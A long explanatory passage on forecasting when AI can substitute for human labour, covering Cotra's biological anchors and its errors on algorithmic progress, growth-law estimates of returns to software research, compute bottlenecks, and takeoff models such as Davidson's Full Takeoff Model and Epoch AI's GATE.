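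Cotra's halving times of two to 3.5 years mean that algorithms improve 1.2-fold to 1.4-fold a year. The measured rates at the frontier are threefold to sixfold a year, which correspond to halving times of less than eight months and less than five months respectively. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective, attributes the error to the choice of task. By the time of Hernandez and Brown's study, matching AlexNet was easy and researchers had already found the simple savings, while the frontier still had plenty of room for improvement. If so, the figure Cotra started from was already too slow, and she adjusted it in the wrong direction.

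According to the retrospective, Cotra and Davidson expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, with algorithms contributing about 1.3-fold, while Epoch AI's data for the following years showed 10.7-fold, with algorithms contributing threefold. About twelve orders of magnitude separated the 10^23 FLOP behind GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020, from the middle of Cotra's requirements. By the waiting-time formula, that takes 22 years at the expected rate and 12 at the measured one, which moves arrival from 2042 to 2032. Correcting only the algorithmic rate gives 2033, and correcting only the growth of compute gives 2038. So most of the error came from algorithms. (Cotra's actual median was later than 2042 partly because chip prices and budgets hit their ceilings in her model.)

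The retrospective also cites a recalculation by John Crox, who put the newer figures into Davidson's model and got 2030. The new growth rates alone moved the date from 2040 to late 2034. The rest of the change came from a lower compute requirement, which Crox adopted after estimating how much research AI could already automate. Other forecasts have also moved earlier. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) reports that central estimates from compute-based models now fall in the 2030s.

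A forecaster can also estimate algorithmic progress more accurately and still get the arrival date wrong by decades. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked superforecasters, people with strong records of prediction, about several of Cotra's inputs. They expected the compute needed for image recognition to halve every 1.6 years, faster than Cotra had assumed for transformative AI, but they expected chip prices to halve only every 4.1 years and spending to double only every 8.4 years. When Hadshar put these numbers into Cotra's model, the median arrival date moved out to about 2090, and spending accounted for more of the change than any other input. The superforecasters had expected the largest training run to cost $35 million by the end of 2024, a figure that developers had passed by 2023.

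Slowing the superforecasters' algorithmic rate to a halving every 2.7 years barely changed the result, probably because Cotra caps total algorithmic improvement at three orders of magnitude. Progress reaches that cap within 16 years at the faster rate and 27 at the slower, so in a forecast centred on 2090 the size of the cap matters more than the speed.

### Capability as a single number

One objection to the formula is that it places every AI system and every job on a single scale of effective compute, although AI is much better at some tasks than others. Cotra's own equation implies this unevenness, because a developer with a given training budget can make much more progress on tasks with quick feedback than on tasks with slow feedback. Cotra expected models trained on short horizons to automate or greatly speed up more than 5% of economically valuable labour, including much customer service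 and routine coding, even if a transformative model needed far more compute.

One reply is that abilities need not be equal as long as they all rise with effective compute. G is then the distance to the hardest task in the set. The results of *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* fit this reply, since one scale works well enough to compare models across very different tests. The scale does not show where the hardest jobs lie on it, but this uncertainty affects the arrival date less when progress is fast. The seven orders of magnitude between Cotra's shortest and longest horizons take almost 13 years to cover at the growth rate she expected, and about six and a half if compute grows fourfold and algorithms improve threefold each year.

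Reasoning models are harder to account for, because training compute leaves out the computation they do when they run. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* acknowledges a bend in the trend around 2024 but considers it too small to matter across twelve orders of magnitude. That is reasonable for a forecast made in 2020. But if only four or six orders of magnitude remain, a one-off gain equivalent to one of them brings the date forward by about a year, so a forecaster has to include it in the estimate.

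### Whether more compute is enough

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky objected that new paradigms do not behave like steady algorithmic progress. *Biological Anchors*, a 2022 review of Cotra's report, also covers this argument. Nobody in 1900 could have built a good aeroplane by spending more on the methods of the day. If AI also needs a new idea, comparing its training compute with a brain's does little to predict when it can substitute for human labour.

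Holden Karnofsky argues in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* that much of this criticism concerns assumptions Cotra did not make about how transformative AI will arrive. In *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, he accepts most of the specific weaknesses critics have found but still values the method as a way to set limits on the date. Epoch AI similarly treats the year when scaling up one giant model becomes affordable as a soft upper limit, because this is a brute-force route and somebody may find a cheaper one first. Many of the methods behind modern AI were also decades old before researchers had enough compute to make them work.

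Yudkowsky agreed that someone might find a route that needs less compute, so he expected AI sooner than Cotra did. He thought that either deep learning would succeed quickly or researchers would find something better well before 2050. He has done better than the report on timing but not, at least so far, on the need for a new paradigm, since progress has come mostly from scaling and improving the existing one. Still, a premise about the hardest remaining tasks can only be confirmed once AI does them, and Cotra's 10% for the possibility that no anchor suffices seems more defensible than zero.

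Research speed could matter more if AI that can substitute for human labour requires an idea nobody has had yet. Such AI would arrive only once somebody has had the idea and developers have enough effective compute. If the idea comes last, halving the pace of research could double the remaining wait, because extra training compute would no longer make up for slower research.

### A constant rate

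The blogger Nostalgebraist argued in a review that the conclusion of Cotra's report depended almost entirely on computation continuing to get cheaper, and added in passing that its algorithmic forecast was based on one paper about image classifiers. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, objected that Cotra's model was overconfident because it used fixed values for quantities that are uncertain and change over time. The model was also overconfident according to the retrospective, since it gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as today's typical median forecast.

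Cotra's ceilings did allow for progress to slow, and she published conservative and aggressive versions of her forecast. But a probability distribution over the rate of algorithmic progress would have shown how much the forecast depended on it. Someone in 2020 who thought 1.3-fold and threefold progress equally likely would have got 2042 and 2033 from the same gap, and would have taken arrival in the 2030s seriously. Sarma and colleagues want independent researchers to run this kind of sensitivity analysis on influential models and to compare the models' predictions with what happens.

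A constant rate is also a much safer assumption over five years than over thirty. Even so, progress could soon slow if investment falls, or speed up if AI starts to do much of the research. The formula also treats c and a as independent, although algorithmic research depends on compute for experiments. If compute growth slows, algorithmic progress will probably slow too, and the wait will be longer than the formula gives when only c changes.

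## What determines the pace of algorithmic research

Once AI does much of the research, a forecaster needs a rule that connects the rate of algorithmic progress to the work behind it. Most forecasters take theirs from a growth model that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. Economists call this kind of model semi-endogenous growth: progress comes from research effort, and each further gain is harder to find than the last. Applied to AI software, the rule is

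growth rate of S = θ × E^λ / S^β

S is software efficiency, E is research effort and θ is a constant that sets the scale. The difficulty term, S^β, rises as software improves. If β is 0.5, a team of fixed size works at half its original pace once software is four times as efficient. The exponent λ describes how much extra researchers help at any one time. If λ is 0.6, doubling the team raises the pace by only about 50%, because some newcomers duplicate work or get in each other's way, which economists call "stepping on toes".

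A team of constant size therefore makes slower and slower progress. To hold a steady rate, effort has to grow fast enough to offset the rising difficulty, which happens when λ times the growth rate of E equals β times the growth rate of S. Rearranging gives

r = λ/β = growth rate of S / growth rate of E

The returns to software research (r) are the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. If a field's cumulative research effort doubles every two years and its software efficiency doubles every year, r is 2.

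### When AI does the research

Suppose AI can do all of a researcher's work, and a company has a fixed stock of chips. Software that is twice as efficient lets the company run twice as many AI researchers, so E becomes proportional to S. The law then reduces to

growth rate of S = constant × S^(λ − β)

If r is above 1, λ is larger than β and progress speeds up as software improves. If r is below 1, progress slows down, even though the number of AI researchers keeps growing.

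Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Eth and Davidson, gives a simple example in which one AI researcher writes one paper a month and the first doubling of efficiency takes two papers. After two months, the same chips can run two AI researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that takes 18, the doublings last 2, 3 and 4.5 months, so progress slows. Here r is about 0.6. If each doubling instead takes only 1.5 times as many papers as the one before, r is about 1.7 and the doublings last 2, 1.5 and 1.1 months. These times never add up to more than eight months, so the equation predicts infinite efficiency by then, though in reality software would reach some physical limit first. Forethought calls this accelerating case a software intelligence explosion because it needs no additional hardware.

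How sharply progress accelerates depends on both r and λ, since each doubling takes 2^(λ(1/r − 1)) times as long as the previous one. If r is 3, λ is 1 and the first doubling takes 30 days, the next three take about 19, 12 and 8 days. If λ is 0.3 instead, they take about 26, 23 and 20 days. When r is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last, but progress can still be fast for a while. For example, if r is 0.7, λ is 1 and the first doubling takes a month, the next four take about 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, and software still improves about thirtyfold within the first year.

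All of this assumes full automation. As long as some research tasks need people, the bottleneck that Tadepalli models also applies, so a forecaster who uses r alone in effect assumes that no such tasks are left.

### Estimates of the returns to software research

Researchers can estimate r before AI automates anything, because the same law should also apply to human researchers. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) estimates r for five kinds of software.

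| Software | Evidence of progress | Central estimate of r | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 255 measurements of the Stockfish program, 2013–2024 | 0.83 | standard error 0.15 |
| Computer vision | Training efficiency doubled every 9 months, 2012–2022 | 1.44 | 0.82 to 2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning | Sample efficiency doubled every 11 months, 2015–2019 | 1.58 | 0.46 to 3.67 |
| SAT solvers (programs for logic problems) | Efficiency doubled every 2 years, 1997–2018 | 3.54 | 1.28 to 6.90 |
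| Linear programming | Efficiency doubled every 6.3 years, 1998–2018 | 1.08 | 0.25 to 3.10 |

(The ranges are 90% intervals.)

The chess data are by far the best. Stockfish's developers publish the playing strength gained with each update, which Erdil and colleagues converted into an equivalent saving in computation. They measured research effort by how many tests of proposed changes the project completed each day. Their estimate of r is slightly below 1, but a value above 1 can't be ruled out. Simply dividing the growth rate of efficiency (55% a year) by that of testing (23%) would have given 2.4. That shortcut is reliable only when growth is fairly steady, and Stockfish's efficiency jumped in 2020 when its developers added a small neural network.

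For the four kinds of software other than chess, Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* uses a single average growth rate each and measures effort by counting the authors who published on the subject. It starts from a very loose prior, which puts r anywhere from about 0.03 to 37, and updates it on that one observation. One observation cannot test whether the law fits, so the paper puts more weight on chess. It also warns that the vision and reinforcement learning figures measure the wrong kind of efficiency. They describe how much compute or experience it takes to train a system, whereas the feedback loop depends on how many AI researchers a company can run.

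Choosing how to measure effort is also difficult. Counting only chess programmers gives a lower r for the same progress than counting everyone working on game-playing programs, because the number of chess programmers grows faster. For the whole US economy, Erdil and colleagues estimated an r of about 0.25, but the number of researchers and productivity rose so closely together that 67 years of data carry about as much information on the separate exponents as three independent years would. They could not rule out that the number of researchers had no effect.

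Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments*, added language models, measuring effort by the number of published papers. Their central estimates for vision, reinforcement learning and language models range from 1.2 to 1.9, according to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026). The intervals are wide and include 1. A count of language papers also misses the work that language researchers borrow from other fields. For example, the transformer uses a type of connection that computer vision researchers made popular.

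All these estimates include only human effort as an input to research and leave out the compute used for experiments, which grew enormously over the same years.

### How labour and experiment compute combine

A company with a fixed stock of chips must divide them between running AI researchers and running the experiments those researchers design. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists both uses as possible bottlenecks, along with human labour, data and the compute for training finished models. Whether a shortage of experiment compute would slow research depends on how easily labour can replace that compute.

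The simplest assumption is the Cobb-Douglas form, named after two economists. With labour L and experiment compute C,

E = L^α × C^(1 − α)

If α is 0.5, ten times the labour with the same compute gives 10^0.5, or about 3.2, times the research effort. More labour always helps, however scarce compute becomes, but each 1% of extra labour raises effort by only α%. When compute is fixed, progress therefore accelerates only if α × λ/β exceeds 1, which is a stricter condition than λ/β exceeding 1.

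Ho and Whitfill used OpenAI's growth after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 to estimate how much harder algorithmic progress is becoming. OpenAI's spending on compute grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold. They guessed that compute made up about two-thirds of its research spending, which in a competitive market implies an α of one-third. Research effort then grew about 3.2-fold a year, while algorithms improved threefold, so λ/β is slightly below 1. Multiplying by α gives about 0.3, and doing the same to the estimates based on papers lowers them to between 0.4 and 0.6. If algorithms improved sixfold a year, the figure from OpenAI's growth would still be only about 0.5. Under Cobb-Douglas with these weights, software progress at fixed compute would slow down over time.

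The constant-elasticity-of-substitution form, or CES, allows labour and compute to be harder to exchange than that. At equal weights,

E = (½ L^ρ + ½ C^ρ)^(1/ρ)

The elasticity of substitution is 1/(1 − ρ). When ρ is 0, the formula becomes Cobb-Douglas. When ρ is negative, labour and compute are complements, and adding labour while compute stays fixed can speed up research only up to a limit. The table shows how many times faster research becomes when only labour grows, ignoring the stepping-on-toes effect.

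| Labour multiplied by | Cobb-Douglas (ρ = 0) | CES with ρ = −0.2 | CES with ρ = −0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.2 | 2.8 | 2.3 |
| 1,000 | 32 | 10 | 3.8 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 24 | 4.0 |
| Unlimited | no ceiling | 32 | 4 |

The three assumptions imply nearly the same pace of research when labour increases tenfold, but very different paces with the millions of AI researchers that a large company might run. Nobody has observed research at that scale.

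A ceiling on effort also means that progress must eventually slow down, because difficulty keeps rising after effort has stopped growing. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, show that with an elasticity below 1, growth accelerates without limit only if β is negative, meaning that ideas get easier to find as software improves. In that case a fixed team of human researchers would already be making faster and faster progress, which they consider fairly implausible. With an elasticity above 1, the condition is again that r is above 1.

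### What AI companies' choices reveal

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure the elasticity using 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, covering staff numbers, wages, compute and the price of renting chips. They reasoned that a company trying to keep its costs down will shift towards whichever input becomes cheaper, and will shift further if that input is a good replacement for the other. The elasticity is the percentage rise in compute per employee when wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute.

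The first specification has two inputs, labour and raw compute. Over the period, compute became much cheaper relative to staff, and compute per employee rose more than proportionally. The estimated elasticity of substitution is 2.58, which means that halving the relative price of compute makes a company use six times as much of it per employee, so labour and compute are good substitutes.

The second specification replaces raw compute with the number of experiments a company can run at close to the size of its largest models. It assumes researchers must test a method at nearly full scale before they can trust it. Training runs grew so fast that each of these experiments became more expensive relative to an employee, even though each operation became cheaper. Companies did not respond by replacing experiments with staff. The estimated elasticity is −0.10, which is impossible in the model but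 statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean additional researchers achieve nothing without additional large experiments.

The two results are opposite because the price of raw compute fell relative to wages, while the price of a frontier experiment rose. In both cases, the companies devoted a growing share of their spending to compute. A growing share means that buyers are substituting towards an input if its price is falling, but that they have no good replacement for it if its price is rising.

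Neither result is solid. Whitfill and Wu had no direct data on experiment compute, so they assumed that every company in every year used one-third as much compute for research as for training, a ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024. That assumption makes the number of frontier experiments constant, even though the second specification is supposed to track it. The first specification has better data. If it were correct, however, controlling for the size of training runs should not have changed the estimate, but the estimate fell sharply. The study is most useful for showing that the disagreement is about how large experiments need to be. Labour can largely replace compute if researchers can learn what they need from small experiments, but not if they need experiments that grow along with the largest models.

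### The case against a compute bottleneck

Davidson defends the first possibility in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), which responds to an argument from Epoch AI. Epoch took an elasticity of about 0.7 from American manufacturing and concluded that compute limits would stop software progress before efficiency had improved tenfold. At equal weights, that elasticity implies a maximum pace of about six times the current one.

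Davidson replies that the manufacturing estimates come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied by about a factor of two, and that nobody has tested the formula over the many orders of magnitude involved in automated research. The estimates also measure the effect of hiring more workers, not smarter or faster ones. *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress, surveyed eight AI researchers, who guessed that progress would go about six times faster if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one. Long-run estimates of the elasticity are also closer to 1, perhaps because firms need time to reorganise production around a newly abundant input. Fast-thinking AI researchers might reorganise a laboratory in days or weeks.

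Research uses compute to run experiments, and each experiment needs less compute as algorithms improve. If efficiency doubles, a company can run twice as many experiments at a given level of capability on the same chips. The number of frontier experiments it can run does not increase, because the largest models grow in step. But Davidson points out that the number of frontier experiments the world could run has fallen considerably over the past ten years, as training runs grew faster than the total supply of AI chips, and that algorithmic progress did not slow down. This is good evidence against an elasticity of zero. It is weaker evidence against a mild bottleneck, because growth in the number of researchers over the same period could have made up for some of the loss.

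Small experiments can be informative. Forethought notes that OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute. However, an AI system doing research with only small experiments could easily have rejected the mixture of experts, which helps mainly in large models. It would have to run experiments of different sizes to learn how a method's benefit changes with scale.

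Davidson's last argument is that a top speed below ten times the current pace is implausible, because unlimited expert labour could, for example, remove bugs before an experiment starts, stop failed runs early and make every piece of code more efficient. He concludes that ρ most likely lies between −0.2 and 0. This estimate rests mostly on intuition and on conversations with AI researchers, and he says that a sceptic could accept a low top speed. He gives a 10–40% chance that software alone could raise effective training compute by five orders of magnitude in under a year. He also thinks that within his range the exact value of ρ makes little difference until labour has grown by about five orders of magnitude, but the gap appears somewhat earlier. At a thousand times the labour, Cobb-Douglas (ρ = 0) already gives three times the pace that ρ = −0.2 does.

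Ho and Whitfill propose experiments to measure how compute affects the pace of algorithmic research. A laboratory could randomly assign researchers different compute budgets and compare how many useful methods each group finds. It could then test whether methods that work in small training runs still work in large ones. The second test is expensive because it requires frontier-scale training runs.

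### Retraining and dividing the work

Even with enough compute, a company has to train a new model before it can benefit from a better training algorithm, and training a leading model takes about three months. Davidson argues in Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that a company can use some of its efficiency gains to shorten training instead of making the model more capable. If training becomes twice as efficient, the company can train an equally capable model in half the time, as long as it can spread the training over enough chips.

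By his central estimate, software has to double about five times before the pace of software research doubles. Allowing for retraining adds a sixth doubling, which the company uses to halve the length of the training run, so acceleration takes about 20% longer. Retraining slows the fastest scenarios the most. In an extreme case where the pace would otherwise double with every doubling of software, it would take two doublings of software instead of one.

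Retraining causes a longer delay if automation arrives suddenly, before companies have had a reason to shorten their training runs. In Davidson's spreadsheet model, which starts with a training run of 100 days and software progress ten times faster than today's, retraining lengthens the explosion from about five months to about 16. If the runs start at 30 days, the explosion takes about ten months. He concludes that an explosion is unlikely to finish in under ten months unless training runs are already short or companies get large gains without retraining, for instance by giving an existing model better tools.

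The exponent λ is supposed to account for the difficulty of dividing work among many researchers, but it breaks down for very large numbers of them. With λ at 0.6, every doubling of the workforce raises the pace by about 50%, whether the workforce grows from ten to twenty or from ten million to twenty million. With enough researchers, the law therefore predicts any pace, including a doubling of efficiency within five minutes. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, instead limits effective research effort to whichever is scarcer, the researchers or the "parallelization technology" needed to divide, coordinate and combine their work. An example of this technology is software that lets a team of AI agents share one project.

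Experiments limit the pace of algorithmic research because their steps have to happen in order. More chips let a company run more experiments side by side, but only faster chips or better methods make each one finish sooner. Coordination also limits the pace, because a million AI researchers are useful only if they pursue different ideas and learn from each other's results, and copies of one model tend to produce similar ideas. Copies also have advantages over people, since a new copy starts with the same knowledge as the others and can read their code and records immediately. Trammell expects a large one-time improvement when AI takes over from human teams, after which the limit would again depend on how fast the coordinating technology improves.

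If that technology improves at least as fast as research effort grows, the usual condition on r still holds. If it improves more slowly than effort but faster than the software itself, progress still accelerates, but later. If it improves just fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the rate of progress once without making progress accelerate indefinitely. In this model, an r above 1 is therefore necessary for an explosion but no longer enough. Hardly anyone has tried to measure the new quantity. Trammell suggests giving progressively larger groups of AI agents a fixed time to work on the same well-defined problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and recording when additional agents stop helping.

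### How much progress could fit into a year

Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, put these quantities into a simulation. It begins when an AI company can replace each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems that each think 30 times as fast, which is 900 times the research labour. Compute stays fixed from then on, and labour and compute combine in the Cobb-Douglas form. The simulation draws its inputs at random from these ranges:

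| Input | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2× | 8× | 32× |
| Returns to software research, r, with compute fixed | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Distance to the limits of software, in years of recent AI progress | 6 | 11 | 16 |
| Combined exponent on labour, λ × α | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

Estimates of the initial speed-up come from surveys of AI researchers, which imply a factor of 10 to 28, and from the growth law, which implies a factor of 15. Davidson and Houlden chose a lower median, partly because weaker AI systems will already have found the easier improvements. The distance to software's limits is the most speculative input. They estimate that software could improve by two to six orders of magnitude before it learns as efficiently as a person, and by another four to ten after that. Every explosion in the simulation eventually ends, because r falls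 steadily to zero as software approaches its limits.

They find about a 60% chance that more than three years of AI progress happen within one year, and about a 20% chance that more than ten years do. They measure these years at the recent overall pace, which includes growth in compute. They attribute half of recent progress to software, so three years of overall progress in one year means six years of software progress. Adding retraining hardly changes the results. In a version where AI speeds up research gradually before taking it over completely, the chance of more than ten years of progress in one year rises to 32%, but that version also starts with a higher r and more room for improvement.

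These odds depend less on accelerating progress than the word "explosion" suggests. With every input at its median, r starts at 1.2 and falls below 1 after software has doubled about eight times, after which progress slows. The equations still give a little over three years of progress in the first year, because research starts out eight times as fast. Lowering r to 0.7, so that progress slows from the beginning, reduces this to about 1.7 years. Keeping r at 1.2 but lowering the initial speed-up to 2 reduces it to only about one year.

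The median of r is also open to challenge. Davidson and Houlden start from the estimate of 1.4 for computer vision and double it, because more efficient training also produces more capable researchers. They raise it to 4 to include gains made after the main training run. Then they lower it to 3 because experiment compute no longer grows, to 1.7 because researchers no longer get the easy improvements that come with each new scale of hardware, and to 1.2 because returns will have worsened by the time AI automates research. The cut from 4 to 3 is small. In their model, with α at 0.5, holding compute fixed should at least halve r if compute had been growing as fast as the number of researchers. They justify the smaller cut by arguing that the most important experiments are frontier experiments, whose number was not growing anyway, and that later-stage improvements need fewer experiments. If r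 were halved at this step, the final estimate would be about 0.8.

The Cobb-Douglas assumption matters even more, because it puts no ceiling on how much adding AI researchers can speed up software progress without more chips. Fitting three years of progress into one requires software to improve at an average of six times its recent pace. That is possible if ρ, which measures how easily researchers can substitute for chips, is −0.2, because the ceiling is then 32 times the recent pace. If ρ is −0.5, the ceiling is only 4 times the recent pace, so no number of AI researchers could do it without more chips.

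The simulation covers only the last stage before AI can do all cognitive work, after AI has automated its own research. At the recent pace, effective compute grows by about three orders of magnitude in three years. If AI that can do every cognitive task requires that much more effective compute than automated AI research does, then in the simulation software progress alone would more likely than not provide it within a year. If too little compute for experiments or too few ways to divide the work held progress to twice the recent overall rate, the same gain would take a year and a half.

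## Growth models of the whole economy

In Davidson and Houlden's simulation, software improves inside one company with a fixed stock of chips. In models of the whole economy, the stock of chips can grow too, because income from AI's work pays for more chips and research. Faster algorithmic research brings forward the date when AI can substitute for human labour, directly through better software and indirectly through the investment that more capable AI attracts.

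### Davidson's Full Takeoff Model

Davidson's 2023 report rests on a simulation called the Full Takeoff Model. Cotra fixed the growth of spending and algorithms in advance, whereas Davidson lets both depend on what AI can already do. At the core, according to *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, are three production functions: one for goods and services, one for hardware research and one for software research. Each is a CES function that combines capital, human labour and effective compute. The simulation then repeats these steps:

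1. The effective compute of the largest training run determines what share of tasks AI can do. Of the six orders of magnitude that Davidson puts between 1% and 100% of tasks, the first two take AI to 20%.
2. The model divides capital, people and computing power between making goods, hardware research and software research. AI can work on the automated tasks, and people do the rest.
3. Research makes chips and software more efficient, with each gain harder to find than the last. For software, r is 1.25.
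4. The sale of goods pays for new capital and more chips, which allow a larger training run. AI can then do more tasks, and the cycle starts again.

In Davidson's model, investment speeds up at "wake-up", when important companies and governments realise that advanced AI could generate tens of trillions of dollars a year. This happens once AI could readily do 6% of the tasks in the economy and 20% of those in AI research. The user has to enter how fast spending grows before and after wake-up.

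In the original settings, the share of world output spent on chips grew by 19% a year, the share of computing power used for training grew by 55%, and world output grew by 3%. Together these made training compute grow about 1.9-fold a year. The share used for training reaches its cap of 10% around 2029, after which training compute grows by only about a quarter a year. The model therefore has a built-in period of slow growth that ends only if AI becomes useful enough.

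The model assumes that AI does a task as soon as it readily could. It also assumes that new chip designs take a year to reach production, but that better software takes effect immediately. Both assumptions make the loop run faster than it would in practice.

### A median of 2043 and a very wide range

In *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*, Epoch AI reports that it programmed the model and ran it with 10,000 sets of inputs. The inputs came from Davidson's probability distributions, in which the median requirement for AGI was about 10^36 FLOP with 2022 algorithms.

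| Share of runs | AI can do 20% of tasks in the economy | AI can do all research tasks | AI can do all tasks in the economy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | by 2027.7 | by 2029.4 | by 2029.6 |
| 20% | by 2030.0 | by 2032.4 | by 2032.7 |
| 50% | by 2038.3 | by 2042.9 | by 2043.3 |
| 80% | by 2058.8 | by 2069.7 | by 2070.3 |

*Description of the Full Takeoff Model* gives a median of 2045 for AGI instead of 2043, presumably from a run with slightly different inputs. This difference is much smaller than the spread of the results. AI became able to do every task within seven years of the report in 10% of the runs, and was still unable to by 2100 in 11%.

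Most of this spread comes from uncertainty about when AI will become widely useful. AI took a median of 2.9 years to go from 20% of tasks to all of them, and between 0.8 and 12.5 years in four-fifths of the runs. The date when AI reached 20% varied by more than half a century.

The median date for automating all research is only about five months before the median date for automating everything. By then, automated research is raising effective compute so quickly that the remaining tasks follow almost at once. In the model, a forecaster who knew the first date could predict the second almost exactly. This result depends on placing every task on one scale of effective compute and ignoring the time needed to build robots and reorganise firms.

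### Changing the growth rate and the distance separately

John Crox's 2025 recalculation moved the date for full automation from 2040 to about 2030. It works as a controlled test of the model because Crox changed the growth of effective compute and the amount that AI still needs, first separately and then together.

| Growth of effective compute before AI speeds it up | Full automation needs 10^36 FLOP | Full automation needs 2 × 10^32 FLOP |
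|---|---|---|
| About 2.5-fold a year | 2040 | 2032 |
| About 12-fold a year | Late 2034 | Late 2028 |

Faster growth brings the date forward by five to six years if AI needs 10^36 FLOP, but by only three to four if it needs 2 × 10^32, because the lower requirement leaves less growth to speed up. Algorithms account for only part of this saving. The original 2.5-fold rate combined 1.9-fold growth in training compute with about 1.3-fold progress in algorithms. (The retrospective on Cotra's report gives Davidson's expected rate as 3.6-fold, which is higher than the interactive model's settings imply.) The new rate combines roughly fourfold growth in compute with threefold progress in algorithms. Measured in orders of magnitude, algorithms supply slightly more than half of the increase, so about three of the five to six years saved can reasonably be attributed to them.

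Even that share depends on research budgets. Crox left r at 1.25, so threefold progress each year required research inputs to grow 2.4-fold a year (2.4^1.25 is about 3). In the original settings, they grew by less than 20% a year. Threefold progress could therefore end without any change in how hard ideas are to find, because companies can't keep more than doubling their research inputs every year.

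Crox put the best systems of late 2024 at about 10^27 effective FLOP, nine orders of magnitude short of the original requirement. If effective FLOP grew twelvefold a year without interruption, systems would meet that requirement by early 2033, almost two years sooner than in the model. The model probably takes longer because it limits the share of computing power used for training to 10%.

Lowering the requirement made the largest difference, about eight years, but it is based on the weakest evidence. Crox judged that AI systems of late 2024, such as OpenAI's o1, could readily do about 2.5% of AI research tasks, weighted by value. The new requirement is based on this estimate and Davidson's guess about the distance from there to 100%. As a rough check of the 2.5% figure, Crox asked whether a researcher earning $500,000 a year would pay about $500 a month for AI tools, equivalent to a little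 over 1% of the work.

Crox's conservative scenario starts from 1% and assumes eight orders of magnitude between that point and full automation, which raises the requirement to 10^35, 2.7 orders of magnitude above the central figure. At twelvefold annual growth, the increase would delay arrival by two and a half years. But the scenario also slows the growth of compute to 1.5-fold a year by the early 2030s and holds algorithmic progress at 1.5-fold, and at that pace the same increase would add nearly eight years. An error in the distance therefore shifts the arrival date much more when research is slow.

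The updated model becomes hard to believe in the two years around full automation, when effective compute rises by about ten orders of magnitude, with six or seven from software and about four from more efficient hardware. The software gain is at least conceivable given Davidson and Houlden's estimate of the room left for improvement. The hardware gain would need several generations of chips in those two years, but the data behind *GATE* show that a single chip plant takes 1.6 to 2.2 years from the start of construction to production. This problem hardly affects the model's date for full automation, because most of the rise in effective compute comes afterwards.

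### How the forecasts for 2025 and 2026 have fared

In Crox's central scenario, AI could readily do about 10% of AI research tasks by the end of 2025, at least 20% by the end of 2026, half by the end of 2027 and all of them by the end of 2028. Nobody measures these shares directly, so checking the forecasts requires rougher evidence. In May 2026, Clark (2026), a co-founder of Anthropic, concluded in *Automating AI Research* that published papers and products already contained everything needed to automate the engineering side of AI development. He thought that models might also supply original research ideas if scaling trends continued. Engineering probably makes up well over a fifth of an AI company's work, and Davidson's definition of "readily" allows a company a year to combine existing tools into a working system. The forecast of 20% by the end of 2026 therefore looks about right or too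 low.

Crox's forecast of training compute has been less accurate. The model predicted that developers would train their 2025 systems with about ten times the compute of GPT-4, or roughly 3 × 10^26 FLOP. According to Kaplan, most of the Claude models released in 2026 used less than a third of that. If capability kept up with the forecast but compute did not, at least at Anthropic, then better algorithms must have made up the difference.

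Two other parts of the update look too slow. In the central scenario, AI barely changes the overall pace of AI progress before 2028, which seems inconsistent with AP's report that Anthropic is already developing AI about twice as fast as a year ago. In the conservative scenario, AI doesn't significantly speed up AI research until the early 2030s. The aggressive scenario was too fast. In that scenario, AI can do every task by the end of 2026, which the high cost of robots and the best models' scores on Epoch AI's own office work both contradict.

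### GATE and the planner who chooses investment

Davidson's model takes the growth rate of investment as an input. Epoch AI's *GATE* instead calculates it from what a rational planner for the whole world would spend. GATE's three modules turn spending into effective compute, effective compute into automated tasks, and automated tasks into economic output. The planner then divides the output between consumption, chips, hardware research, software research and ordinary capital, and the cycle repeats.

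The automation module needs two main numbers. T is the effective compute at which AI can do every task, and Δ is how many orders of magnitude below T AI starts to take over a growing share of them. If f₀ is the share already automated at the start, and d is how many orders of magnitude the best system is below T, then once d is less than Δ

share of tasks AI can do = f₀ + (1 − f₀) × (1 − d/Δ)

With Δ at 4, each order of magnitude automates another quarter of the tasks that were left at the start. A developer can also make a model more capable without further training by letting it compute for longer on each task. By default, 100 times more computation at run time substitutes for 10 times more in training, up to a limit of about 300 times more in training. AI can therefore do a difficult task some time before it can do it cheaply enough to replace many people.

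Effective compute grows when the planner buys chips or pays for research. Better software improves every chip that the world already owns, whereas better hardware improves only new ones, and about 30% of the stock wears out or becomes obsolete each year. Buying chips quickly is expensive. If x is the yearly purchase as a multiple of the existing stock, then with the default settings

total cost = value of the existing stock × ((1 + 2x)^4 − 1) / 8

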